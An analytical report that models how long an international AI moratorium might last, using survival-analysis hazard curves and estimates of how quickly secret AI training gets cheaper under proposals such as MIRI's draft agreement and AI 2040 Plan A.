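# How long could an AI moratorium last? Modelling the cumulative chance of a breach as secret development gets cheaper

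## What does it mean to give an AI moratorium an annual chance of being broken?

An AI moratorium, or halt, is an enforced international ban on training AI systems above a set level of capability or computing power. Most people who propose one fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every cognitive task, and want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for roughly this kind of ban, but no government has yet agreed to one.

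A moratorium could fail in any year, and one failure is enough to end it. Actuaries and reliability engineers face the same problem when they predict how long a person or a pump will last. They estimate the chance of failure in each year, given that none has happened so far, and combine those yearly chances to calculate the chance of failure over a longer period.

### Two proposals

The strictest detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. FLOP here counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, also called its training compute. Runs between 10^22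 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is lower than the training compute of some models that anyone can already download.

The coalition would also forbid anyone to gather more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chip limit reinforces the training limit, because a 16-chip cluster running at half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic would need around two years to perform 10^24 operations. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because they would let a small cluster do what now takes a large one.

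The other proposal is Plan A, the path recommended in *AI 2040*, a long scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China strike a deal in 2029, place nearly all the world's AI chips under mutual inspection and make AI research public. Development continues under a ceiling that both countries raise together, then pauses around 2035, when AIs are at about the level of the best human experts. Those AIs work on safety during the pause, and work towards superintelligence resumes in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, according to the post that launched the scenario (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Plan A therefore fully halts development for only about five years, but the deal has to hold for eleven.

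### Why some want decades

MIRI's halt would protect alignment research, the effort to make an AI system's goals match what people intend. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but might still be too short, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. They want an agreement that could last for decades, even if leaders later settle for less. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a research field with a several-year track record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work, but nobody can predict when either condition would be met.

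Some supporters of a long halt want time for slower projects. One is whole brain emulation, which is running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Another is raising human intelligence so that more capable people can work on the alignment problem. If the enhancement is done in embryos, researchers must first develop a working method and then wait for the children to grow up, so the benefit is unlikely to arrive in much less than twenty-five years.

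*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) surveys other plans on this scale. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit superintelligence for two decades. Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium on making new AI chips, if it started soon enough, might delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly even without controls on existing chips or on research.

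Plan A expresses some sympathy for a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S, but doubts that it would last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the view that even a well-implemented Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". According to Plan A, the case for Plan S is stronger the more stable the deal looks, and the more unhelpful or dangerous it looks to train more capable AIs early in the deal. The first condition concerns the yearly chance of a breach, and the second concerns alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also gives instability over time as a main reason Plan A does not recommend a shutdown.

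### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a breach happens now, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rates over a halt of T years gives the cumulative hazard, H(T). The survival probability is the chance of reaching year T with no breach:

S(T) = exp(−H(T))

An illustrative halt has a hazard rate of 1% a year for its first ten years and 3% a year for the next ten. The cumulative hazard is 10 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.4. The survival probability is exp(−0.4), or 67%, so the chance of a breach within twenty years is 33%. This is less than 40% because a halt can end only once, so the later hazard applies only if the halt has lasted that long. Multiplying the yearly survival probabilities (0.99 ten times, then 0.97 ten times) gives 66.7%, almost the same as the exponential formula, which treats the risk as continuous instead of applying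 it once a year.

In this example the hazard rate in year 20 is 3%, which is the chance of a breach that year given that none has happened yet. Seen from the start, the chance that the breach falls in year 20 is only about 2%, because there is a nearly one-in-three chance that the halt is broken earlier. A leader in year 19 should use the 3%, but someone deciding whether to begin a twenty-year halt needs the cumulative chance of a breach over all twenty years.

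A hazard rate of 3%, like the other rates here, is a judgement about a single case. No one could observe it as a frequency, because the world would probably have only one such halt, or a few at most. People can inform the judgement with comparisons and estimates of its parts.

### Which event ends the halt?

A breach is the first event that ends the halt's protection. In a covert breach, a secret project completes a prohibited, dangerous AI system before anyone stops it. In an open breakdown, a major signatory withdraws or openly resumes development. If inspectors or spies find a violation and end it before it produces a dangerous system, it counts as a stopped attempt, and the halt continues. It is also not a breach if all parties decide to lift the ban because its conditions have been met.

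The choice of event can change the answer by decades, as an invented history makes plain:

| Year | What happens | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Inspectors find a company running 60 undeclared chips and close the site | Stopped attempt |
| 14 | Intelligence agencies expose a state's secret training project, and the state dismantles it under sanctions | Stopped attempt |
| 19 | A signatory shuts inspectors out for eight months, then lets them back in | Serious impairment, no breach |
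| 27 | A major signatory withdraws and resumes development | Open breakdown: the halt ends |
| 30 | A secret project in another country completes a dangerous system | Too late to be the breach |

By the definition above, this halt lasted more than twenty years, ending in year 27. It ended in year 6 if the first violation counts as the end, or in year 19 if serious impairment does. One event in six years suggests an annual chance of about 17%, while one in twenty-seven years suggests less than 4%. Anyone comparing two estimates of how long treaties last should therefore check first that both count the same kind of event.

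The two kinds of breach also have different consequences. After a covert breach the dangerous system already exists, whereas an open breakdown restarts the race, and the time remaining depends on what the halt left in place. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that the data centres built under it would speed up AI research after a collapse unless someone destroyed them.

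### Breaking the hazard into parts

A single yearly rate for "someone breaks the halt" is hard to estimate directly. It becomes easier to argue about in pieces:

covert hazard = capable actors × yearly chance that each tries × chance that the attempt is not stopped in time

total hazard = covert hazard + hazard of open breakdown

A capable actor is a state, company or group that could afford and staff a prohibited project. Suppose there are ten of them, each has a 1% chance of starting a project in a given year, and 5% of projects escape being stopped. The covert hazard is then 10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year, with an attempt about once a decade. Two actors, each with a 0.5% chance of starting a project and a 50% chance of not being stopped, would produce the same hazard, but with only one attempt a century on average. Better inspection could greatly reduce the hazard in either case.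 Limiting the number of capable actors matters most where new ones are about to appear.

Averaging across actors can understate the chance of a breach. Suppose nine of the ten actors are minor ones, each with a 0.5% chance of trying and a 1% chance of escaping detection, and the tenth is a great power with a 5.5% chance of trying and a 41% chance of escaping. The averages are still 1% and 5%, so multiplying them together and by ten still gives 0.5%. Calculating each actor's chance and adding them gives 2.3%, nearly all of it from the great power. Whenever the actors most inclined to cheat are also the best at hiding, the calculation has to treat each type of actor separately. The model should also allow for a delay, since a project that starts in year 12 may finish in year 15 or later.

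The covert hazard and the hazard of open breakdown can be added even if they are not independent, as long as each is the rate for a halt that is still intact. The two are probably connected. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A rising covert hazard could therefore raise the hazard of open breakdown too.

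### Why falling cost bears on all three covert factors

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a project that needed 10,000 chips at the start of a halt would need about 14 chips six years later, below the draft's 16-chip limit. The restrictions on research are meant to break this trend, but how far they could is an open question.

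As projects get cheaper, more actors can afford one. Each actor may also be more likely to try, since there is less to lose if the project fails and less chance of punishment if it is small enough to escape notice. This effect is less certain than the others, because low cost alone gives nobody a motive. A small project is also harder to stop: it uses less electricity, fewer chips and fewer people who might talk, and it may finish sooner. Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *Introducing Plan A* that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, a deal between countries that do not trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Carlsmith (2026) notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that as methods improve, chips that inspectors missed at the outset can produce more capable AI, so a stockpile that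 was harmless in year 1 may be dangerous in year 15.

Because the three factors multiply, modest growth in each makes the covert hazard grow much faster. In this report's reference case, which is an illustration, the covert hazard starts at 0.5% a year and doubles every ten years. That doubling requires each factor to grow by only 26% a decade, or a little over 2% a year.

The annual chance of a breach does not have to rise, though, because inspectors gain experience and monitoring technology improves. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, highlights a passage in which reliable lie detection for humans makes agreements more stable than ever, because anyone planning to cheat would need an excuse for refusing the test. That technology is speculative, but if a model lets the cost of secret development fall for forty years while holding detection fixed, much of its conclusion is built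 into those assumptions.

### What others have estimated

No one appears to have published a full curve for the chance of a breach over twenty or forty years of an AI halt. Published work covers parts of the problem, such as how much computing power a country could hide or how quickly training gets cheaper. The closest thing to an overall figure is Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, as reported by Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

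A 48% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is a hazard rate of about 6.5% a year. That is thirteen times the reference case's starting covert hazard, but the two rates measure different things. The 48% includes serious impairment, which the invented history above did not count as a breach, and it applies to a deal that lets development continue for years under inspection. It is closer to a generous estimate of open breakdown than to an estimate of successful cheating.

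It also covers only the first decade. If the annual rate stayed at 6.5% in the second decade, the chance of collapse or impairment within twenty years would be 73%. If the early years were more dangerous and the rate fell to 2% after year ten, the chance would be 57%. If the rate doubled after year ten, it would be 86%.

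## What do annual breach rates imply for lasting twenty or forty years?

If the chance of a breach is the same every year, p, the halt lasts T years with probability (1 − p)^T, because the yearly survival probabilities multiply. The rates in this table are illustrative.

| Annual chance of a breach | Survives 20 years | Survives 40 years | Years until a breach is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
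| 0.5% | 90% | 82% | 138 |
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 69 |
| 2% | 67% | 45% | 34 |
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 1.5% | 7 |

If the annual risk of a breach stays constant, a moratorium's chance of lasting forty years is the square of its chance of lasting twenty. At a 2% annual risk, it has about a 67% chance of lasting twenty years and a 45% chance of lasting forty.

We can also start from a desired chance of survival and work back to the acceptable risk. The chance of survival is exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so a 90% chance allows a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.9), or 0.105. Over forty years, that averages 0.26% a year, or about one breach in 380 years. A 50% chance of lasting forty years allows 1.7% a year. For a twenty-year halt, both limits double, to 0.53% and 3.5%.

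These limits apply to the average annual rate, so the rate can exceed them in a few years if it is low enough in the others. But four years at 2.6% would use up all the risk that a 90% chance of lasting forty years allows.

A constant hazard also implies that a thirty-year-old halt is as likely to fail next year as a new one. *A comparative analysis of parametric survival models and machine learning methods*, a paper on breast cancer prognosis, describes this assumption as often impractical for medical data because patients' risks change. The assumption is at least as doubtful for a halt if secret projects get cheaper every year.

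### A hazard that doubles every ten years

The simplest rising hazard grows by the same percentage each year. It carries the name of Benjamin Gompertz, who used it in 1825 to describe how death rates climb with age:

h(t) = h0 × exp(gt)

Here h0 is the hazard at the start and g is its growth rate. The time the hazard takes to double is ln(2)/g, so doubling every ten years means g = 0.0693, or about 7% a year. Integrating the hazard from the start to year T gives the cumulative hazard:

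H(T) = h0 × (exp(gT) − 1) / g

*How Uncertain is the Survival Extrapolation?* (Kearns, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) lists this formula among seven standard ones that health economists use to extend the results of short clinical trials over patients' lifetimes.

In the reference case, the covert hazard starts at 0.5% a year and doubles every ten years. Over twenty years it doubles twice, so exp(gT) is 4 and the cumulative hazard is 0.005 × 3 / 0.0693 = 0.216. The chance that the halt lasts that long is exp(−0.216), or 80.5%. Over forty years the hazard doubles four times, so exp(gT) is 16 and the cumulative hazard is 0.005 × 15 / 0.0693 = 1.08. The chance of lasting forty years is therefore 34%. The halt's median life, after which a breach is more likely than not to have occurred, is about 34 years.

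| Year | Hazard rate in that year | Hazard added over the previous ten years | Cumulative hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.14 | 0.22 | 80.5% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.29 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 40 | 8% | 0.58 | 1.08 | 34% |

A cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for medical researchers, suggests reading it as the expected number of events if the event could repeat. If governments could restore the halt immediately after every breach, and the hazard kept rising on the same path, they should expect about one breach in forty years.

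The fourth decade adds more risk than the first three put together, so a record without breaches is less reassuring than it seems. The halt starts with an 80.5% chance of lasting twenty years, but if it lasts that long, its chance of lasting another twenty is only 42%. A halt with a constant 2% annual hazard has the same median life of 34 years, yet it is less likely than the reference case to survive to year 20 (67%) and more likely to survive to year 40 (45%). Two people could therefore agree on a halt's median life and still disagree about how likely it is to last twenty years.

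For a moratorium to have a 90% chance of lasting forty years with this growth, the hazard would have to start at about 0.05% a year, a tenth of the reference case. The reference case's 0.5% is already above the 0.26% average that a 90% chance allows, so a hazard starting there would have to fall, halving about every nineteen years.

These figures count only covert breaches. Actuaries often add a constant to Gompertz's curve for deaths that have little to do with age, and a constant could similarly represent the risk that the moratorium breaks down openly. An illustrative 1% a year would lower the chance of the moratorium lasting 20 years from 80.5% to 66%, and of it lasting 40 years from 34% to 23%. The median duration would fall to just under 28 years.

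### What halving the hazard buys

Suppose better inspection permanently halves the covert hazard, so that it is half as large in every year as it would have been. If the hazard were constant, this would double the halt's median life. With a growing hazard the gain is much smaller. Setting the cumulative hazard equal to ln(2) and solving for T gives the median life:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × ln(2) / h0)

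Halving the initial hazard, h0, adds about one doubling time to the median life, which is about ten years in the reference case. There, g × ln(2) / h0 is 9.6, so the 1 added to it in the formula matters little. Halving h0 doubles the 9.6, which adds nearly ln(2) to the logarithm and therefore nearly ln(2)/g, the doubling time, to the median life.

An annual breach risk that starts at 0.25% and doubles every ten years reaches 0.5% in year 10. From then on, it follows the original curve, which started at 0.5%, with a ten-year delay. The small risk of a breach during the extra decade reduces the gain from ten years to 9.3.

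| Starting hazard | Median life if the hazard stays constant | Median life if it doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 34 years |
| 0.25% | 277 years | 43 years |
| 0.125% | 555 years | 53 years |
| 0.05% | 1,386 years | 66 years |

Under Gompertz growth, halving the hazard can never add more than one doubling time to how long a moratorium lasts at a given chance of survival, and it adds less when that chance must be higher. For example, it lengthens the period over which survival stays above 90% from 13 years to just under 20. Faster growth makes the problem worse. If the hazard doubled every two years, the median life would be 11 years and halving the hazard would add only two.

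This is discouraging for anyone hoping that one large improvement in enforcement would make a long halt safe. Even a tenfold cut in the hazard adds 32 years to the median. Slowing the hazard's growth can do more than a one-off cut. Stretching the doubling time from ten years to twenty would by itself raise the median from 34 years to about 51.

### Does the hazard have to grow like that?

Gompertz growth makes sense if whatever drives the hazard changes by a steady percentage each year, as the cost of computing has tended to do. The hazard could instead rise in a straight line from zero, as it would if one more country gained the necessary expertise every year, starting from none, and each was equally likely to cheat successfully.

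A straight line is one case of the Weibull curve, another of the standard formulas in Kearns and colleagues' list:

H(T) = λ × T^γ, with h(t) = λ × γ × t^(γ − 1)

The number λ sets the overall level of risk, and γ sets how the risk changes over time. The hazard is constant if γ is 1, rises linearly if γ is 2, and falls if γ is below 1. If the number of capable actors and the share of projects that escape both rose linearly from zero, their product would grow with the square of time, and γ would be 3. A rising Weibull hazard always starts at zero, which is hard to believe if some state could begin cheating on the day the agreement takes effect.

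In a third case, the hazard rises for a while and then levels off. This could happen if every state that would ever want to cheat could already afford to, if the computing power needed for a dangerous system stopped falling, or if inspection began to improve as fast as evasion. The cumulative hazard is then the total up to the levelling point plus the final annual rate times the remaining years.

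The next table compares four illustrative halts, all with the reference case's 80.5% chance of lasting twenty years.

| How the hazard changes | Hazard in year 20 | Survives 40 years | Survives 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.1% | 65% | 52% |
| Follows the reference case to year 20, then stays at 2% | 2% | 54% | 36% |
| Rises in a straight line from zero (Weibull, γ = 2) | 2.2% | 42% | 14% |
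| Keeps doubling every ten years (reference case) | 2% | 34% | 1% |

Nobody could tell these halts apart by whether they had lasted twenty years, and three of them have almost the same hazard in year 20. Over forty years, however, the chance of survival ranges from about one in three to about two in three, and by year 60 it depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

The annual hazard in the reference case must eventually level off. Before year 80 it would pass 100%, but the number of countries is finite and the share of secret projects that escape detection cannot exceed 100%. Levelling off helps only if it happens early enough. A ceiling of 8% a year would take effect in year 40, by which time the reference halt would probably have failed already.

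If the hazard falls fast enough, a halt may never be breached. *The mortality of companies*, a study of how long firms survive, points out that the chance of survival approaches zero only if the cumulative hazard grows without limit. A hazard that starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years adds up to just 0.144 over all future time, which gives a halt an 87% chance of never being breached. If the hazard instead levels off at any rate above zero, a breach is certain eventually, though it may take centuries.

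The annual hazard seems unlikely to fall steadily over forty years if development keeps getting cheaper, but it could plausibly fall for the first few. Inspectors would still be looking for hidden chips at the start, and the new institutions would be untested in a crisis. The hazard might therefore follow a bathtub curve, starting high, falling as the halt became established, and rising again later. If the reference case includes an extra early hazard that starts at 3% and halves every three years, survival drops from 80.5% to 71% at year 20, and from 34% to 30% at year 40. The effect is limited because the extra hazard soon fades.

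Even with data, it would be hard to choose between the curves. Kearns and colleagues fitted all seven of their models to four invented datasets, each with 400 patients followed for at most a year, and extrapolated the results over a lifetime. For the same dataset, the estimated uncertainty about average survival differed by as much as sevenfold between models. It differed even where the models' central estimates were nearly identical. An AI halt has no track record, so the case for any of these curves has to rest on an argument about what causes the hazard to change.

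### A race with an uncertain finish

A deadline of twenty or forty years is a simplification, because nobody knows when alignment research, brain emulation or other work that a halt protects would be finished.

Suppose the work has a constant chance u of finishing in any year, given that it has not finished yet, and the halt has a constant hazard h. In any short interval, the chance that the work finishes is proportional to u and the chance of a breach is proportional to h. Whichever happens first decides the race, so the work finishes first with probability

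u / (u + h)

If the work takes thirty years on average, u is 1/30, or 3.3% a year. The work then finishes before a breach 77% of the time if the annual breach hazard is 1%, 62.5% if it is 2%, and 40% if it is 5%.

These figures are somewhat generous, because a constant finishing rate gives the work a 28% chance of being done within ten years. That is a poor description of a project with several steps that have to happen in order, though it might be fair for a problem that one clever idea could solve. If the work instead has three successive stages, each with a constant finishing rate of 10% a year and so an average length of ten years, the halt has to outlast all three, and the chance of success is the cube of 0.1/(0.1 + h). At the other extreme, if the work always took exactly thirty years, the chance of success would be the halt's probability of surviving to year 30.

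| Hazard of a breach | Constant finishing rate, 30-year mean | Three ten-year stages | Exactly 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| 2% a year | 62.5% | 58% | 55% |
| 5% a year | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Reference case | 63% | 59% | 60% |

The last row averages the halt's probability of surviving to each possible finishing date, weighted by how likely that date is. This method works for any curve. In the reference case, where the work takes thirty years on average, the chance of success is around 60% however the finishing dates are spread. The spread matters much more if the work takes sixty years on average. A constant finishing rate then gives a 41% chance of success, while three stages averaging twenty years each give only 25%, because success depends almost entirely on finishing early, which is less likely with three stages.

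### How long would brain emulation take?

Recent estimates of when whole brain emulation might arrive range from the late 2040s to well into the next century.

Near the optimistic end, *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) suggests that the first convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These dates depend on researchers first emulating a much smaller brain, such as a fruit fly's, and Schons allows that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) also puts human emulation a few decades away, but it describes a large 2025 review of the field that Schons led and one of the institute's researchers co-wrote, so it should not count as a second opinion.

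Other forecasts put human brain emulation later. On the prediction site Metaculus, the 173 forecasters who answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) gave a combined estimate of November 2073. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024. The median respondent gave human brain emulation a 10% chance by 2075, a 50% chance by 2125 and a 90% chance by 2200. Fewer than one in eight of the people contacted replied, and the answer options were coarse, with none between 2095 and 2125. The survey is still the broadest sample of relevant scientists available.

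The startup Eon Systems is far more optimistic about the early steps. It plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026). Eon has an obvious interest in sounding confident, and it describes emulating a human brain only as a long-term goal.

For a halt that began in 2027, these dates suggest horizons of roughly 20, 45 and 100 years.

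| Horizon | Constant 1% hazard | Reference case to year 20, then 2% | Reference case | Average hazard allowed for 90% survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 82% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 0.53% |
| 45 years | 64% | 49% | 21% | 0.23% |
| 100 years | 37% | 16% | Practically zero | 0.11% |

The choice of curve hardly matters if Schons's optimistic date is right. But if the median neuroscientist is right, a halt has almost no chance of lasting long enough unless the annual chance of a breach stops rising.

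A halt meant to produce emulated researchers would probably also have to last beyond the estimated dates for the first emulation. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many people's data, without any particular person's memories or personality. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum memo, argues that Schons's estimate also seems to leave out learning. An emulation whose connections never change might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it would be of little use for years of alignment research.

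The halt could also slow work on brain emulation, because it forbids the superintelligent AI that might speed that work up. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, lists AI as something that could accelerate emulation, which the experts expect in the distant future or after human-level AI, if at all. The forum memo estimates that with help from superintelligent AI, emulation might take only a year or so, limited mainly by the time needed to grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a human brain.

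How much a halt would delay the work is less clear. Schons doubts that AI would shorten the schedule dramatically, because much of the work involves handling brain tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can go. Some of the useful AI also already exists. PATHFINDER, a Google program that traces neurons in brain images, cuts the human checking involved by a factor of about 80. The draft by Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current, safe AI applications, so it might leave tools like PATHFINDER in use.

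If the work finishes at a constant annual rate u and breaches occur at a constant annual rate h, the odds that the work finishes first are u to h. Halving u therefore lowers those odds as much as doubling h. A ban on AI research that halved the breach rate but doubled the time needed for emulation would leave the odds unchanged.

More funding for brain emulation could improve the odds of finishing it before a breach. According to the memo, fewer than 500 people work specifically on the problem. The memo is pessimistic about extra funding, largely because new laboratories take years to build and human-level AI would probably arrive first. A moratorium that held would remove that deadline. If funding cut the average finishing time from thirty years to twenty, then with a 2% annual breach hazard, the chance of finishing before a breach would rise from 62.5% to 71%. Achieving the same through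 enforcement alone would mean cutting the hazard to about 1.3%.

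## How fast does secret AI development get cheaper during a halt?

In the reference case, the covert hazard doubles every ten years. The real pace would depend heavily on how quickly a secret project gets cheaper. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips now would need only about three chips after two years.

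Those estimates cover a period when AI companies bought more computing power every year and published many of their methods. A halt would stop much of that buying and publishing, so progress should be slower, but nobody has measured how much slower.

### Training, chips and use

Three separate trends make AI cheaper. One is algorithmic progress, which reduces the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level. Despite its name, it includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

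Chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. MIRI's draft agreement limits unmonitored clusters by computing capacity, not price, so cheaper chips would make an illegal cluster easier to afford without letting anyone legally own more. If the trend continued, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $9,000 ten years later. The moratorium on chip production that Barnett and colleagues describe would slow or stop this trend.

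The third trend is the falling cost of using a model that has already been trained. Epoch AI found that the price fell 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold a year at three levels of capability. These falls reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as better software. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models, but only about 3-fold when it counted only open models and removed the effect of cheaper chips.

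This 3-fold fall in the price of use is easily confused with the 3-fold fall in training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three well-known estimates that all imply costs halve every six to eight months, but argues that the estimates describe different things. Someone who wants to build a prohibited system has to train it first, so the price of use matters mainly once a dangerous model exists.

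### Where 3× and 60× come from

The 3× figure comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model relating how well a language model predicts text to its size, its training data and the year. The compute needed for the same performance fell about threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the period. The study covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. It didn't cover post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

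The 60× figure comes from Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) compared the training compute of models released between 2023 and 2025 with their average scores on ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher found the first model to reach it, then every later model that reached it with less compute than any before, and fitted a line through them. The slope of each line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The median fall was 16× per year. An average weighted by how much Scher trusted each line was 57×, rounded to 60× in the title.

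The individual slopes range from about 2× to 30,000× a year because each line is based on only a handful of models. One reader objected that the result depended on two models built with unusually wasteful amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher recalculated without them, the average was 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the reader withdrew the objection. The reader still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, but agreed that 3× was too low. Scher forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2× and 200×.

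Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such rates. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40× a year.

Barnett's remaining source is Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review written for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess is 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. He also concedes that the 2024 estimate has a serious weakness, because it assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) got 6×, 10× and 20× from three methods.

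The range of 3× to 60× covers only the central estimates. With error bars included, the pretraining estimates in Ho's review run from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

### Catching up with a known capability

Scher measured catch-up, the fall in the training compute needed for a capability that someone has already demonstrated. Followers have an advantage over the first developer because they know the capability is possible, and often roughly how to achieve it. They can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the larger model's training compute.

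Distillation helps a small project copy an existing capability, but it does not by itself take anyone beyond the best model available to copy. If a halt starts before anyone has built a dangerous system, a secret project has nothing dangerous to distil. It would have to build the first one itself, and 60× is probably much too fast a rate for that. If a company trained a dangerous system shortly before the halt, and a secret project could get its outputs or methods, the catch-up rate would be a better guide.

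The difference may sometimes be smaller. Scher points out that extra compute might bring sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, which would make better algorithms especially valuable there. A project trying to surpass existing models could also use them to write code or generate practice problems.

### When would 16 chips be enough?

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. At 40% of that speed, the 16 H100s that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored would perform, in a year of 3.15 × 10^7 seconds,

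16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

The faster figure given earlier, of 10^24 FLOP in about two years, assumes lower-precision arithmetic and slightly better use of the chips.

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system needs 10^26 FLOP when the halt begins. That is 500 times the cluster's yearly output. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, a year's output will be enough after ln(500)/ln(*a*) years. The table also covers starting requirements ten times lower and a hundred times higher.

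| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^25 FLOP needed at start | 10^26 FLOP needed at start | 10^28 FLOP needed at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60× | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 3× | 3.6 years | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 1.3× | 15 years | 24 years | 41 years |
| 1.15× | 28 years | 44 years | 77 years |

The project would then need another year to train the system.

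The 10^26 figure is an assumption. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, which is one reason they propose a low limit. A dangerous system might need more compute than anyone has ever used, or much less if someone finds the right method. The compute required also depends on when the halt begins, since progress before then lowers it.

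The assumption hardly matters when progress is fast. If it is wrong by a factor of 100, the date moves by about four years when progress runs at 3× a year, but by 33 years at 1.15×.

The rate also determines how much a tighter chip limit would help. Lowering the limit from 16 H100s to 4 would delay a secret project by 15 months at 3× a year, but by ten years at 1.15×. A project that hid 160 chips instead of 16 would be ready about two years sooner at 3×, and 16 years sooner at 1.15×.

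### How effective would a research ban have to be?

At 3× a year or faster, 16 chips are enough within ten years under every assumption in the table. A halt of twenty or forty years therefore depends on its research restrictions as well as its chip limit.

Those restrictions would have to slow progress a lot. Progress compounds, so it is naturally measured on a logarithmic scale, where two tenfold gains count as twice as much as one. On that scale, slowing progress from 3× a year to 1.3× means preventing 76% of it, and slowing it to 1.15× means preventing 87%. If the normal pace is Ho's 10× a year, a ban would have to prevent 89% or 94% to reach the same two rates.

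The reference case, in which the covert hazard doubles every ten years, also requires slow algorithmic progress. If the hazard doubles each time the compute needed falls tenfold, the reference case implies progress of only 1.26× a year. That link between compute and hazard is a guess, since it depends on how many more actors would try and how many would escape detection. At 3× a year, the hazard would double about every two years, and the halt's median duration would fall from 34 years to less than 12. At 1.15× a year, the chance of the halt lasting forty years would rise from 34% to 59%.

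### Do better algorithms need big computers?

A limit on chips might achieve some of what a research ban would. If researchers need large experiments to find better methods, taking away their computers would slow them down even where nobody was monitoring them.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence for this when they tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and compared the compute needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested cut compute by less than tenfold, and adding others from published research brought the total to less than 100-fold. They argue that most of the remaining gain came from improvements that help large models more than small ones.

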